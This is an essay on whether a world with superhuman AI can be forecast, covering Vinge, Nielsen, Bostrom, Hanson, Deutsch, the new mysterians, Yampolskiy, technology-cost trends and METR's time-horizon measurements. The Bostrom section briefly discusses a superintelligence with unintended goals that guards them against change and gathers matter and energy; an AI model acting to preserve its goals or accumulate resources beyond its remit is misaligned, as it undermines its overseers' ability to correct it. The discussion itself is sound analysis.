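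Rice's theorem also leaves open whether people can predict a particular program. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print "no" will never print "yes". Like Church's theorem, which MacIntyre used, Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works in every case. It also doesn't apply to questions with a deadline. Someone can find out whether a program will print "yes" within its first million steps by running it for a million steps. Doing this with a superintelligence might be slow or dangerous, but those practical difficulties don't follow from the theorem.

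### Nielsen on limits and probabilities

Undecidability limits superintelligences as well as the people trying to predict them. The physicist Michael Nielsen used this point in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He also relied on physical limits, which, like the ban on perpetual motion, apply no matter what people invent. For example, special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to expect that no machine will signal faster than light.

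Nielsen added that people haven't yet worked out all the limits that follow from known physics. In 1982, for example, two groups of researchers proved that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. They used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s.

Nielsen took another example from the theory of computation. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, a computer must find the output of an enormous logic circuit, given only a short description of the circuit. Nielsen wrote that computer scientists had proved that neither classical nor quantum computers can solve it efficiently, but the proof covers only ordinary deterministic computers. Most experts would expect the same of quantum computers, though nobody had proved it. A superintelligence might find that the experts are wrong about quantum computers, but it could not overturn the proof for deterministic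 ones.

Nielsen considered an event predictable to some degree whenever the evidence supports giving its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by superhuman AI.

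Unequal probabilities are enough to refute the claim that nothing at all can be predicted, but that is a low standard. A forecaster who says 0.51 instead of 0.5, and is right about the chance, improves her expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.2499. A useful forecast needs probabilities that differ much more. Nielsen's physical limits supply some forecasts of this kind, though he admitted that the limits were arguably not very interesting. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economics, which are already hard to forecast.

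Nielsen also doubted that superhuman machines would take over everything people care about. They might prefer some niche that humans don't occupy, and the rest of human life would then be as predictable as before. He pointed out that humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth. Vinge liked the comparison and agreed that humans and superhumans might coexist, but worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain in human territory. Vinge had earlier suggested that superhumans might achieve any goal that a human could state and measure, but he granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that even they could not attain.

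### Bostrom on goals

In his comment, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonisation in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. He thought the most detailed forecasts would come from values, because a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world fit its values and would get those values from its makers. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was built, and work out what the world would look like if each one prevailed. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", because history, once on one of these tracks, would follow it to the end.

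This is Vingean uncertainty applied to the whole future, and its weakness, like that of the spectator's forecast, is that it assumes the forecaster knows the goals. Bostrom considered that a superintelligence might end up with values its makers had not intended, but he treated this as the result of a serious mistake. His example of a strange goal was a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches. The chance of such a mistake has the same effect as the chance of an upsetting discovery in the previous section. The tracks are informative if the chance is small, but if it is large, the forecaster has to add all the values that nobody would have chosen, and she can't list those.

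He also assumed that the goals would last. He wrote that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and that it is a mistake to expect it to revolt in favour of some worthier aim. This is reasonable for deliberate changes by a single agent with a definite goal. An agent that wants park benches can foresee that a version of itself with other wants would build fewer of them. The argument is less convincing for Vinge's merging and splitting minds, where it may be unclear which agent is protecting which goal. The forecast from economic rationality has a similar problem, because competitors that can merge may stop competing.

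The colonisation forecast is easier to defend. Matter and energy are useful for making almost anything, so even without knowing their goals, a forecaster can expect many superintelligences to gather them. Bostrom later called this idea "instrumental convergence". The forecast still fails for a superintelligence whose goals are modest or purely local.

Hanson met the same objection when he offered his own paper as an example of mathematical predictions about life after the singularity. In a mailing-list post of July 1998, Dan Clemmensen praised the paper's reasoning but complained that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence's structure and motives. Clemmensen was right that such forecasts are conditional. They still have some value, because a forecaster can also assign a probability to the assumptions, but her final answer can't be much more certain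 than those assumptions.

Bostrom points out that if the future were strictly unpredictable, there would be no reason to try to steer it. That consequence doesn't show that the claim is false, but it is a problem for anyone who asserts strict unpredictability and also gives advice, as Vinge did in 1993. He wrote that people were free to set the starting conditions in ways "less inimical than others", although he warned that, as with an avalanche, they might not know which nudge was right. By 2007 he was more consistent, and accepted that a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical almost by definition.

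### Hanson's fog

Hanson agreed with Vinge that minds able to copy and modify themselves would make the future harder to see, but he wrote, "I see no sharp horizon", only a view that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". He pointed out that Vinge had used present-day ideas about minds to work out how strange future minds might be, which would have been impossible if those ideas did not apply to future minds at all.

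In a fog, forecasts get gradually worse the further ahead they reach, while at a wall they suddenly become no better than giving every possibility equal odds. A forecaster can measure that distance in years or in discoveries, and the two measures diverge if discoveries speed up. In the previous section's example, the chance of an upsetting discovery was 0.1 in a decade and about 0.65 in a century. If superhuman minds made discoveries ten times as fast, the chance would reach 0.65 within a decade. If they made them a thousand times as fast, it would reach 0.65 in about five weeks, and a forecaster measuring in years would have trouble telling the fog from a wall.

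Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. Vinge argued that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He inferred that machines able to run such simulations faster still would bring another jump. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as processors do. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains had not become any faster. He added that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

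Finney answered that computers might so far have done too little of the world's thinking to make much difference. Hanson replied that even if they came to dominate the economy and kept growing at the same rate, output might double about every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Even that rate would cause forecasters serious trouble. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes a century to become about nineteen times larger, while one that doubles every two years takes eight and a half years. If discoveries that upset forecasts keep pace with growth, a century's worth of them would arrive in less than a decade.

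He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and that some of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked anyone who tried. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers in turn. Like Bostrom's point about steering, this objection is about the effects of a belief, not whether it is true. But people who stop forecasting because they expect to fail will never find out whether their forecasts would have failed.

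### Vinge's answer

Vinge was surprised that the commentators of 1998 mostly accepted that someone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, but doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that such a machine could be built. Three years earlier, in a *Wired* interview recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Vinge had said that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". He now retreated to the milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable", though he still leaned towards the strong one.

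He also described a kind of superhuman that would fit the milder claim. He suggested that self-awareness is probably a very small part of what the human mind does. A superhuman might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's, supported by vast unconscious work, and so resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. A forecaster could then treat its decisions much like those of a president with a large and brilliant staff. She might have a fair idea of what the president wanted, though she could not know what the staff would advise.

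Hanson found the milder claim hard to object to, partly because it is vague. "Less understandable" doesn't specify how much less, or limit how accurately broad results could be forecast. By 16 September Hanson had given up trying to pin the idea down, and wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

Vinge did not keep to the milder wording either. In 1998 he had retreated to a claim he could defend, but he still believed the stronger one. He made the flatworm comparison in 2007, and in the 2008 interview he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

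Vinge still made forecasts. He told Hanson that if the change came slowly, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". In the message that exasperated Hanson, he ranked what he thought could happen. The first possibility was a very sudden takeoff from large numbers of small networked devices. The second was that programmers would never learn to manage complex systems, so there would be no singularity. Third, and equally likely, were the enhancement of human intelligence by machines and a gentle merging of people and technology into something larger. Vinge called betting on such things "really foolish" and gave no probabilities, so his forecasts can't be given a Brier score.

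## The view that human understanding has no fixed ceiling, and its critics

In his 1998 comment, Hanson objected that Vinge's goldfish comparison puts all minds on a single scale and assumes that no mind can understand one much higher on it. He thought goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Since people can think abstractly, the goldfish's failure does not show that people would be unable to understand a much more advanced mind.

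Hanson drew on theories of language, logic and computation, which distinguish sharply between general systems and restricted ones. Traffic lights can give only a few signals, but a language with words for "not", "if" and "every" can express endlessly many claims, including a full description of how traffic lights work. Hanson thought animals had impressive specific skills but little ability to abstract from their experiences or communicate them. If understanding the best future minds required new concepts, he expected that somebody could explain those concepts to us or that we could develop them ourselves.

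As evidence, he mentioned how much researchers had learned about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. But people invented quantum computing, so the example shows only that they can keep developing their own concepts. He also wrote that some really stupid computer programs could understand almost anything people explained to them in enough detail. Such a program could store statements and draw inferences from them, which is much less than people usually mean by understanding.

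Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, went further and suggested that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings can understand the same things. He was answering Yudkowsky, who wrote that superhuman "Powers" would be beyond human comprehension. Sullivan pictured all truths as a square, and the truths that somebody can reach by reasoning as a branching tree inside it. In this picture, a newborn Power might find everything people have ever learned as obvious as counting, and quickly explore several more layers of branches. But it would still be on the same tree, and a broad-minded human with enough time could follow it.

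Sullivan compared a Power and a person to two computers, one with 16 megabytes of memory and the other with 4 kilobytes. The first has about four thousand times as much memory, but both are computers. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe in another such step above humans. But he called his thesis very vague, and he accepted that people might lack the memory to hold all the parts of some ideas and that beings who thought a thousand times faster might overwhelm us. So even if he is right, a superintelligence could be incomprehensible in practice.

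### From universal machines to universal explainers

Deutsch has given the fullest version of this view. It starts from a discovery by Turing, who in 1936 described a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time from a tape. The machine looks up a rule, such as "in state 3, if the symbol is 1, write 0, move left and go to state 5", follows it, and repeats. Turing showed that a single machine of this type, called a universal machine, can imitate any other whose rules are written on its tape. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same work, because each step requires only looking up a rule and writing a symbol.

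In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch divided his argument into a part about hardware and a part about concepts. Together with what he wrote in *The Beginning of Infinity*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal machine with enough time and memory can perform any computation that any other computer can.
2. The human brain is universal, apart from its limited speed and memory.
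3. Any other mind is a physical system, so a universal machine could compute whatever it computes.
4. Its hardware can therefore be better than ours only in speed and memory, and we can add both by using computers.
5. If some idea remained out of our reach even then, part of the world would be explicable only to superhumans. Deutsch thinks that believing this is no better than believing in myths.
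6. So people can understand anything that can be understood. In Deutsch's term, they are "universal explainers".

The first four steps concern what people can compute, but the conclusion is about what they can understand. Readers in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, objected that computing and understanding are different. One cited the philosopher John Searle's example of a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that his written replies pass for those of a Chinese speaker. He carries out the computation without understanding the words. In the same way, he could work through a superintelligence's program by hand and get all its answers without understanding the reasons for them.

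People can also understand the result of a computation without carrying it out. For example, a person can tell that a million sevens multiplied together give an odd number without working out its 845,099 digits. Even carrying out a computation may not be enough to understand its result.

Another reader replied that Deutsch doesn't confuse the two, and the passages quoted in the discussion support this. Deutsch treats the claim that we might be "qualitatively unable" to understand something as a separate question from speed and memory. He also said in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that a universal machine has almost no knowledge built in, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to program it. He therefore avoids the confusion, but his conclusion has much less support because the universality of the hardware no longer establishes it.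 When he wrote about whether every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, he called his view a guess.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers replies to critics of his work on superintelligence, one of whom treated intelligence as a matter of which class of computations a system can perform. Chalmers answers that a single class covers everything from mice to Einstein. If so, belonging to that class can't explain why Einstein understood relativity and mice don't. Deutsch could agree, because he told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it in enough detail. He would say the ape lacks the right program. But then he has to show that the human program, unlike the ape's, can understand every possible explanation.

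A different objection to the fifth step is that quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural. The astrophysicist Martin Rees used this comparison to suggest that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains too. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls Rees's view the more scientific one, because natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Deutsch answers that if other beings had special brain parts for certain concepts, those parts would only compute something, so engineers could build artificial ones and connect them to human brains. That may be right, but the person who then understood the concepts would be an altered human.

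Patel also asked whether people with very low literacy could explain quantum computing, citing a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level, at which people can't total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that anyone without brain damage could, if they acquired the necessary ideas and wanted to learn. He compared them with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study it. Patel thought differences in ability were a simpler explanation, and pointed out that identical twins raised apart get similar scores on intelligence tests. Even if Patel is right, slow learners may eventually understand the same things as everyone else. But if any failure to understand can be blamed on missing ideas or lack of interest, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against Deutsch's view.

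### When a difference of degree is decisive

Vinge summed up Hanson's view as saying that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in some general way, "though perhaps slowly". The speed can matter a great deal. If a superintelligence produced a proof a billion lines long, a person who read one line a second without sleeping would finish in about 32 years. Someone who read for 2,000 hours a year, as in an ordinary job, would need about 139 years. A mind that read a million times as fast would finish in under 17 minutes.

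Even a reader who makes only one mistake per million lines should expect to make about a thousand in a billion lines. By the end, she would also have forgotten most of the beginning. In the discussion of Deutsch, one participant argued that limits of quantity amount to limits of quality, because a finite memory restricts which theories a person can entertain. Another answered that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Paper solves the storage problem, but a person still can't think about everything written on it at once.

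However, a very long proof may have a short explanation that people can understand. Adding up the whole numbers from one to a billion, one at a time, takes about a billion lines. But pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on gives 500 million pairs that each add up to 1,000,000,001, so the total is 500,000,000,500,000,000. This method takes a few lines and, unlike the long addition, explains the answer. A billion-line proof is therefore beyond human understanding only if nobody can find a short explanation of why it works.

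### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers think there are things humans could not understand even with more time, because the human mind lacks the concepts it would need. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) describe this position in *The end of science?* to criticise it. Its holders are often called "new mysterians", and Colin McGinn has developed it in the most detail. In 1989 he defined a type of mind as *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if minds of that type cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it.

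McGinn thinks that people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. Chemists, for example, explain why ice melts by describing how water molecules hold together and how heat shakes them apart. He argues that consciousness can't be explained like this, because conscious states aren't made of brain parts the way ice is made of molecules. He thinks there is a correct and entirely natural theory of how the brain produces consciousness, but that human minds aren't built to understand it. A different kind of mind might not find it difficult. This answers Deutsch's comparison with myths, since McGinn's view involves nothing supernatural.

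The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which humans are able to understand even if nobody has solved them yet, from *mysteries*, which they are not. His usual example is a rat that learns to run many mazes but can never learn one in which it must turn at every prime-numbered fork, because it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky regards it as a truism that humans have such limits too, because the abilities that let us do science are a biological endowment, and any endowment that makes some theories easy to find will put others out of reach. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors did not need to understand the whole universe to have children, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could.

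The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument that did not rely on evolution. He argued that every finite mind has built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He considered the idea of a mind without such bounds incoherent. If he is right, there would also be thoughts that a superintelligence could not think. His argument doesn't show that a superintelligence could think everything we can and more, or that any particular thought it had would be beyond us.

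A typewriter with no letter E illustrates the dispute. It can produce endlessly many texts but never the word "the", so unlimited length doesn't rule out a strict limit on content. Yet two typists could agree that QQ stands for E, and then they could write anything. Hanson, Sullivan and Deutsch think human thought can always make up for a missing concept in some similar way. Fodor could reply that the code works only because both typists already know the letter E, and that if nobody had ever had the concept, nobody could use QQ to stand for it.

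### Yampolskiy on explanations

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that no human will be able to completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain AI decisions.

In one of his examples, an AI system uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. A list of all the facts and the network's internal weights would be accurate, but nobody would learn much from it. An explanation with only the one or two most important facts would be easy to follow, but it would omit at least 98 others that affected the decision. This short explanation is close to the truth if two facts account for nearly all the difference between applicants who succeed and those who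 fail, but it covers at most 2 per cent of the reasons if all hundred count equally.

Yampolskiy supports the first claim with a counting argument about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one. So no method can give each of the eight its own shorter description, and the same holds for any length. Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation simpler than a copy of the entire model. But the strings that can't be compressed are those without a pattern, and a system that makes good decisions in new cases must have found patterns. This objection doesn't fully answer him, since a description a thousand times shorter than an enormous model may still be too long to read.

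Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard, treating the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it was correct. His example is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. If the opponent has three possible replies to each of the 11 moves before mate, the full proof covers 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play. But a human player may see the point at once if someone tells her that the king can't leave the corner. An explanation can be incomplete without being inaccurate. Saying that a kettle boiled because it was on the stove leaves out the motion of some 10²⁵ molecules, but it is true and explains why the kettle boiled. Similarly, a mortgage applicant who learns that she would have been approved if she had asked for £10,000 less has learned something exactly true and useful.

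Yampolskiy's evidence for the second claim is weaker. He suggests that people could not understand any concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ scores rank people against other people, and nobody knows how to measure the difficulty of a concept on the same scale. On the usual scale, a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, which fewer than one person in 10²² would reach. Yampolskiy has also argued that a human mind can never fully understand another mind that has many more possible states. But a child can completely understand a twelve-digit counter, which has a trillion possible states.

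### Tools, notation and groups

Boudry and colleagues reply that the new mysterians should have asked what people can understand with tools, not what a brain can understand on its own. People use instruments, notation and computers to see ultraviolet light, reliably multiply two twenty-digit numbers and model the climate. An unaided brain can do none of these, yet nobody concludes that the climate is beyond human understanding. Boudry and colleagues stress that people can also combine these aids in endlessly many ways.

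Notation lets people work out things they can't picture. Nobody can visualise a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but its properties are easy to calculate. Sliding a square along a new direction makes a cube, and sliding a cube along a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners at the start of the slide and 8 at the end, so the tesseract has 16. The tesseract has 12 edges from each of the starting and ending cubes and 8 traced by the moving corners, for a total of 32.

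Boudry and colleagues separate two limits that they think McGinn and Chomsky confuse. *Representational closure* means that people can never form an accurate theory of some part of the world. *Imaginative closure* means that they can form the theory but never grasp it intuitively. Physicists have an extremely accurate theory of the quantum world, although Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. McGinn claims that the correct theory of consciousness is inaccessible, but much of his evidence is the confusion people feel when they think about it. People felt similar confusion about quantum mechanics and still found the theory.

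The confusion is not always permanent, either. Physicists who have worked with quantum theory for years can often tell what result to expect before they calculate it. They rely on comparisons with waves and other familiar things. Each comparison is wrong in some way, but it helps to correct the others. Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that human brains, adapted to slow objects and weak gravity, could never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since then.

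All of this is good evidence that being baffled by a problem now doesn't mean humans can never understand it, but it doesn't show that tools can overcome every limit. Boudry and colleagues ask the mysterians to prove that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would solve a given mystery. Nobody can prove that, because nobody can predict future knowledge, but for the same reason nobody can promise that the right tool will be found. The comparison with instruments is also imperfect, because an X-ray film shows something invisible in a picture that a doctor can understand, while a computer may solve a problem with a correct answer that nobody understands. Boudry and colleagues accept that science could advance beyond human comprehension in this way.

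They expect any limit to be less like a wall than a swamp, in which each step takes more effort but none is impossible. But the growing effort can also stop people. If every discovery took 10 per cent more work than the one before, the 101st would take nearly 14,000 times as much work as the first.

Boudry and colleagues rely most heavily on the argument that groups can understand more than any individual. They doubt that any single scientist understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, a particle first detected in 2012, but hold that the scientific community does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "distributed comprehension". Hanson used the same idea in 1998 to argue that even if one person can cope with only so much complexity, people working together face no such limit.

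It isn't clear whether a group can understand something that none of its members understands. If a thousand people divided the billion-line proof between them and worked 40 hours a week, they could check it in about seven weeks. If each reported that her million lines were correct, the group would have excellent reason to believe the theorem, but perhaps no one in it could say why the theorem is true. Each reader would then be like the man in Searle's Chinese room, who follows rules without understanding Chinese, and adding more readers doesn't obviously produce understanding. By contrast, the engineers who build an airliner can together trace an unfamiliar fault, predict the effect of a new wing and train their successors, though none of them knows every part. If understanding consists of such abilities, the engineers understand the airliner as a group.

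The engineers can do this because they have good summaries of each other's work. Suppose someone could summarize every thousand lines of the proof in one line, and then every thousand of those lines in one more. The top level would be a thousand lines long, which a person could read in 17 minutes. A reader who doubted a step could trace it down through the three levels in about 50 minutes. One person could then understand the whole proof in outline and any part of it in detail. This works only if the summaries keep what matters, and Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions no summary can.

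### In principle or in practice

The two sides disagree less about what people can understand in practice than their language suggests. Sullivan accepted that faster minds might leave people behind, and Deutsch's argument relies on computers or brain implants to help people keep up. Yampolskiy writes that some decisions will never be explainable "even in principle", but he also allows that people might be in the same class as superintelligent machines if they had infinite time. The two sides still disagree about whether anything would be incomprehensible even with unlimited time and tools.

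Whether human understanding has a ceiling depends partly on what counts as a tool. If tools include rebuilding a brain until it works like a superintelligence, that brain could understand whatever a superintelligence can, but few people would call that human understanding. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch expected that a slowly augmented version of himself could come to understand anything, but doubted that this future self could explain it all to him as he is now.

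If human brains have to stay as they are, Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether every true explanation can be divided into parts that a human can grasp and then put back together in a way that a human can follow. Deutsch thinks it can, while McGinn thinks there is at least one exception, the explanation of consciousness. Neither has proved his view. Many decisions don't depend on who is right. For example, knowing that she could read the billion-line proof in 32 years doesn't help someone who has a week to decide whether to rely on it.

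## The view that measured trends can be extended

A person may be able to measure a technology without understanding it. If the measurements have risen or fallen at a steady rate for twenty years, she can extend that rate for another ten without knowing what engineers will invent in the meantime. This is trend extrapolation, the method Moore used in 1965. Popper objected that a trend may stop when the conditions behind it change. That is true of any single trend, but a forecaster can use the records of many technologies to estimate how large the errors from such changes have been.

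### How unpredictable inventions produce a steady rate

Suppose the makers of a product run 200 small research projects a year, each with an even chance of success, and each success cuts the product's cost by half a per cent. Nobody can say which projects will succeed, but in about 19 years out of 20, between 86 and 114 of them will, so the cost will fall by between 35 and 44 per cent. If the makers instead put all their money into one project with an even chance of cutting the cost by 39 per cent, the cost will either fall by 39 per cent or stay the same.

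The inventors' actions are equally unpredictable in both cases, but only the first has a predictable outcome. That outcome is predictable only if the projects are small and numerous, and succeed or fail mostly independently. If all 200 projects relied on the same government grant, they could all fail together.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) make the same case from data. They accept that each technology's cost rises or falls in a given year for its own reasons, but find the long-term trends consistent enough to forecast without knowing those reasons. Coal, for example, costs about what it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation. Nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive since the first commercial plant opened in 1956. Over roughly the same period, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330. A sceptic may object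 that these trends could reverse over the next twenty years, making coal cheap and solar expensive. The strength of that objection depends on how often such reversals have happened.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost p of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

p = p₀e^(−at),

where p₀ is the starting cost, a the rate of improvement and t the time in years. Wright's law replaces time with experience. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time x, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

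p = Bx^(−w).

Here B is the cost of the first unit and w measures how fast people learn. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) traces the idea to Theodore Wright's 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes. Wright thought labour costs fell because workers gained experience and got better tools. He considered only improvements in how a fixed design was made, but later forecasters have applied his law to products whose designs keep changing.

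If Moore's law is the true cause of falling prices, a government that wants cheap solar panels can only wait, but if Wright's law is, the government can make prices fall faster by buying more panels.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining these two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit chance variation in the past data along with the trend.

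The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal had pointed out earlier. Suppose that total production also grows exponentially, so that x = Ae^(gt). Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

p = p₀(x/A)^(−a/g),

which is Wright's law with w = a/g. Nagy and colleagues found that total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so their data can hardly show which law describes the cause. It also means that agreement between the two laws is weak confirmation. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law gives too high a forecast, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount.

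### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond's main contribution is a formula for how wrong an extended trend is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock whose standard deviation is K. Later years don't undo a shock, because the cost carries on from wherever the shock left it. A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes takes their average as her estimate of μ and extends it for t years. The variance of her error in y is then roughly

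K²(t + t²/m).

The first part comes from t new shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance. The second comes from the error in her estimate of the drift. She estimates the drift by averaging m changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. The same error is added every year, so over t years that variance is multiplied by t².

Farmer and Lafond found that K tends to be larger for technologies that improve faster. For one that improves by 10 per cent a year, their fitted line gives a K of about 0.1. With 20 yearly changes to learn from, the errors grow like this:

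| Years ahead | New shocks (t) | Misjudged drift (t²/m) | Typical error, as a factor | Forecast fall in cost, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 2.4 | 20 |

A typical error of 1.5 means that about two times in three, the true cost will lie between two thirds and one and a half times the forecast. At thirty years the error is large, but much smaller than the forecast improvement. In practice the forecaster must also estimate K from the same 20 changes, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and raises the thirty-year error to about 2.5. When she forecasts further ahead than her data reach back, error in her estimate of the drift adds more to the forecast error than new shocks do.

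Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies. They report that it predicts the size of the errors well if it allows shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, which makes the predicted errors somewhat larger than those in the table. Their longest hindcasts covered twenty years, so the thirty-year figures are extrapolations. Several of the technologies had abrupt changes in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. A forecaster needs this kind of record to estimate u, the chance that an unforeseen discovery upsets a forecast.

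But the record covers only technologies whose costs fell. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed the 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. Removing them is reasonable for a forecaster who already has data showing a long fall in a technology's cost. In 1956, when solar and nuclear power were both new, a forecaster could not have known which of them belonged in the sample.

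### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length, T. It then runs an AI system on each task about six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

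chance of success = 1/(1 + (T/H)^b),

where b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When T equals H the chance is one half, so H is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours. It usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using a revised set of tasks, it estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. In February 2025 the best horizon was about 60 minutes. If it doubled every 207 days, just under seven months, it would reach 60 × 2^(365/207) minutes, or about 3.4 hours, a year later. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach about 17 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released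 in February 2026.

The 89-day trend comes closer, but nobody could have used it in February 2025, because METR fitted it in January 2026, after measuring most of 2025's leading systems. The slower trend was available then, but its forecast was too low by a factor of about 3.5.

A miss of that size is not extraordinary for something that grows so fast. Extending Farmer and Lafond's line to a quantity that doubles every 207 days gives a K of about 0.95. With six years of data, the typical error only one year ahead is then a factor of about 2.8. This is a rough guide, since the line comes from falling costs, none of which fell as fast as the time horizon rose. But it suggests that a trend can look very straight on a chart and still give poor forecasts a year or two ahead.

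### How well METR can measure the horizon

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to show where it would fail. If the starting point of 60 minutes is right, 5 hours implies a doubling time of 157 days and 66 hours implies 60 days. Both are shorter than the old doubling time of seven months, but they differ from each other by a factor of more than two.

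METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its method in March 2026. The 60-minute figure predates the correction and the 12-hour figure does not, so the two are not strictly comparable. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours with these tasks are unreliable. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

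The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. If every human time is double the true value, every horizon is too, and the ratios between horizons stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

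Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may have been easy because it fell between 2 and 30 minutes. The growth from one hour to twelve is above that range, so the finding doesn't explain the recent speed-up.

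In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

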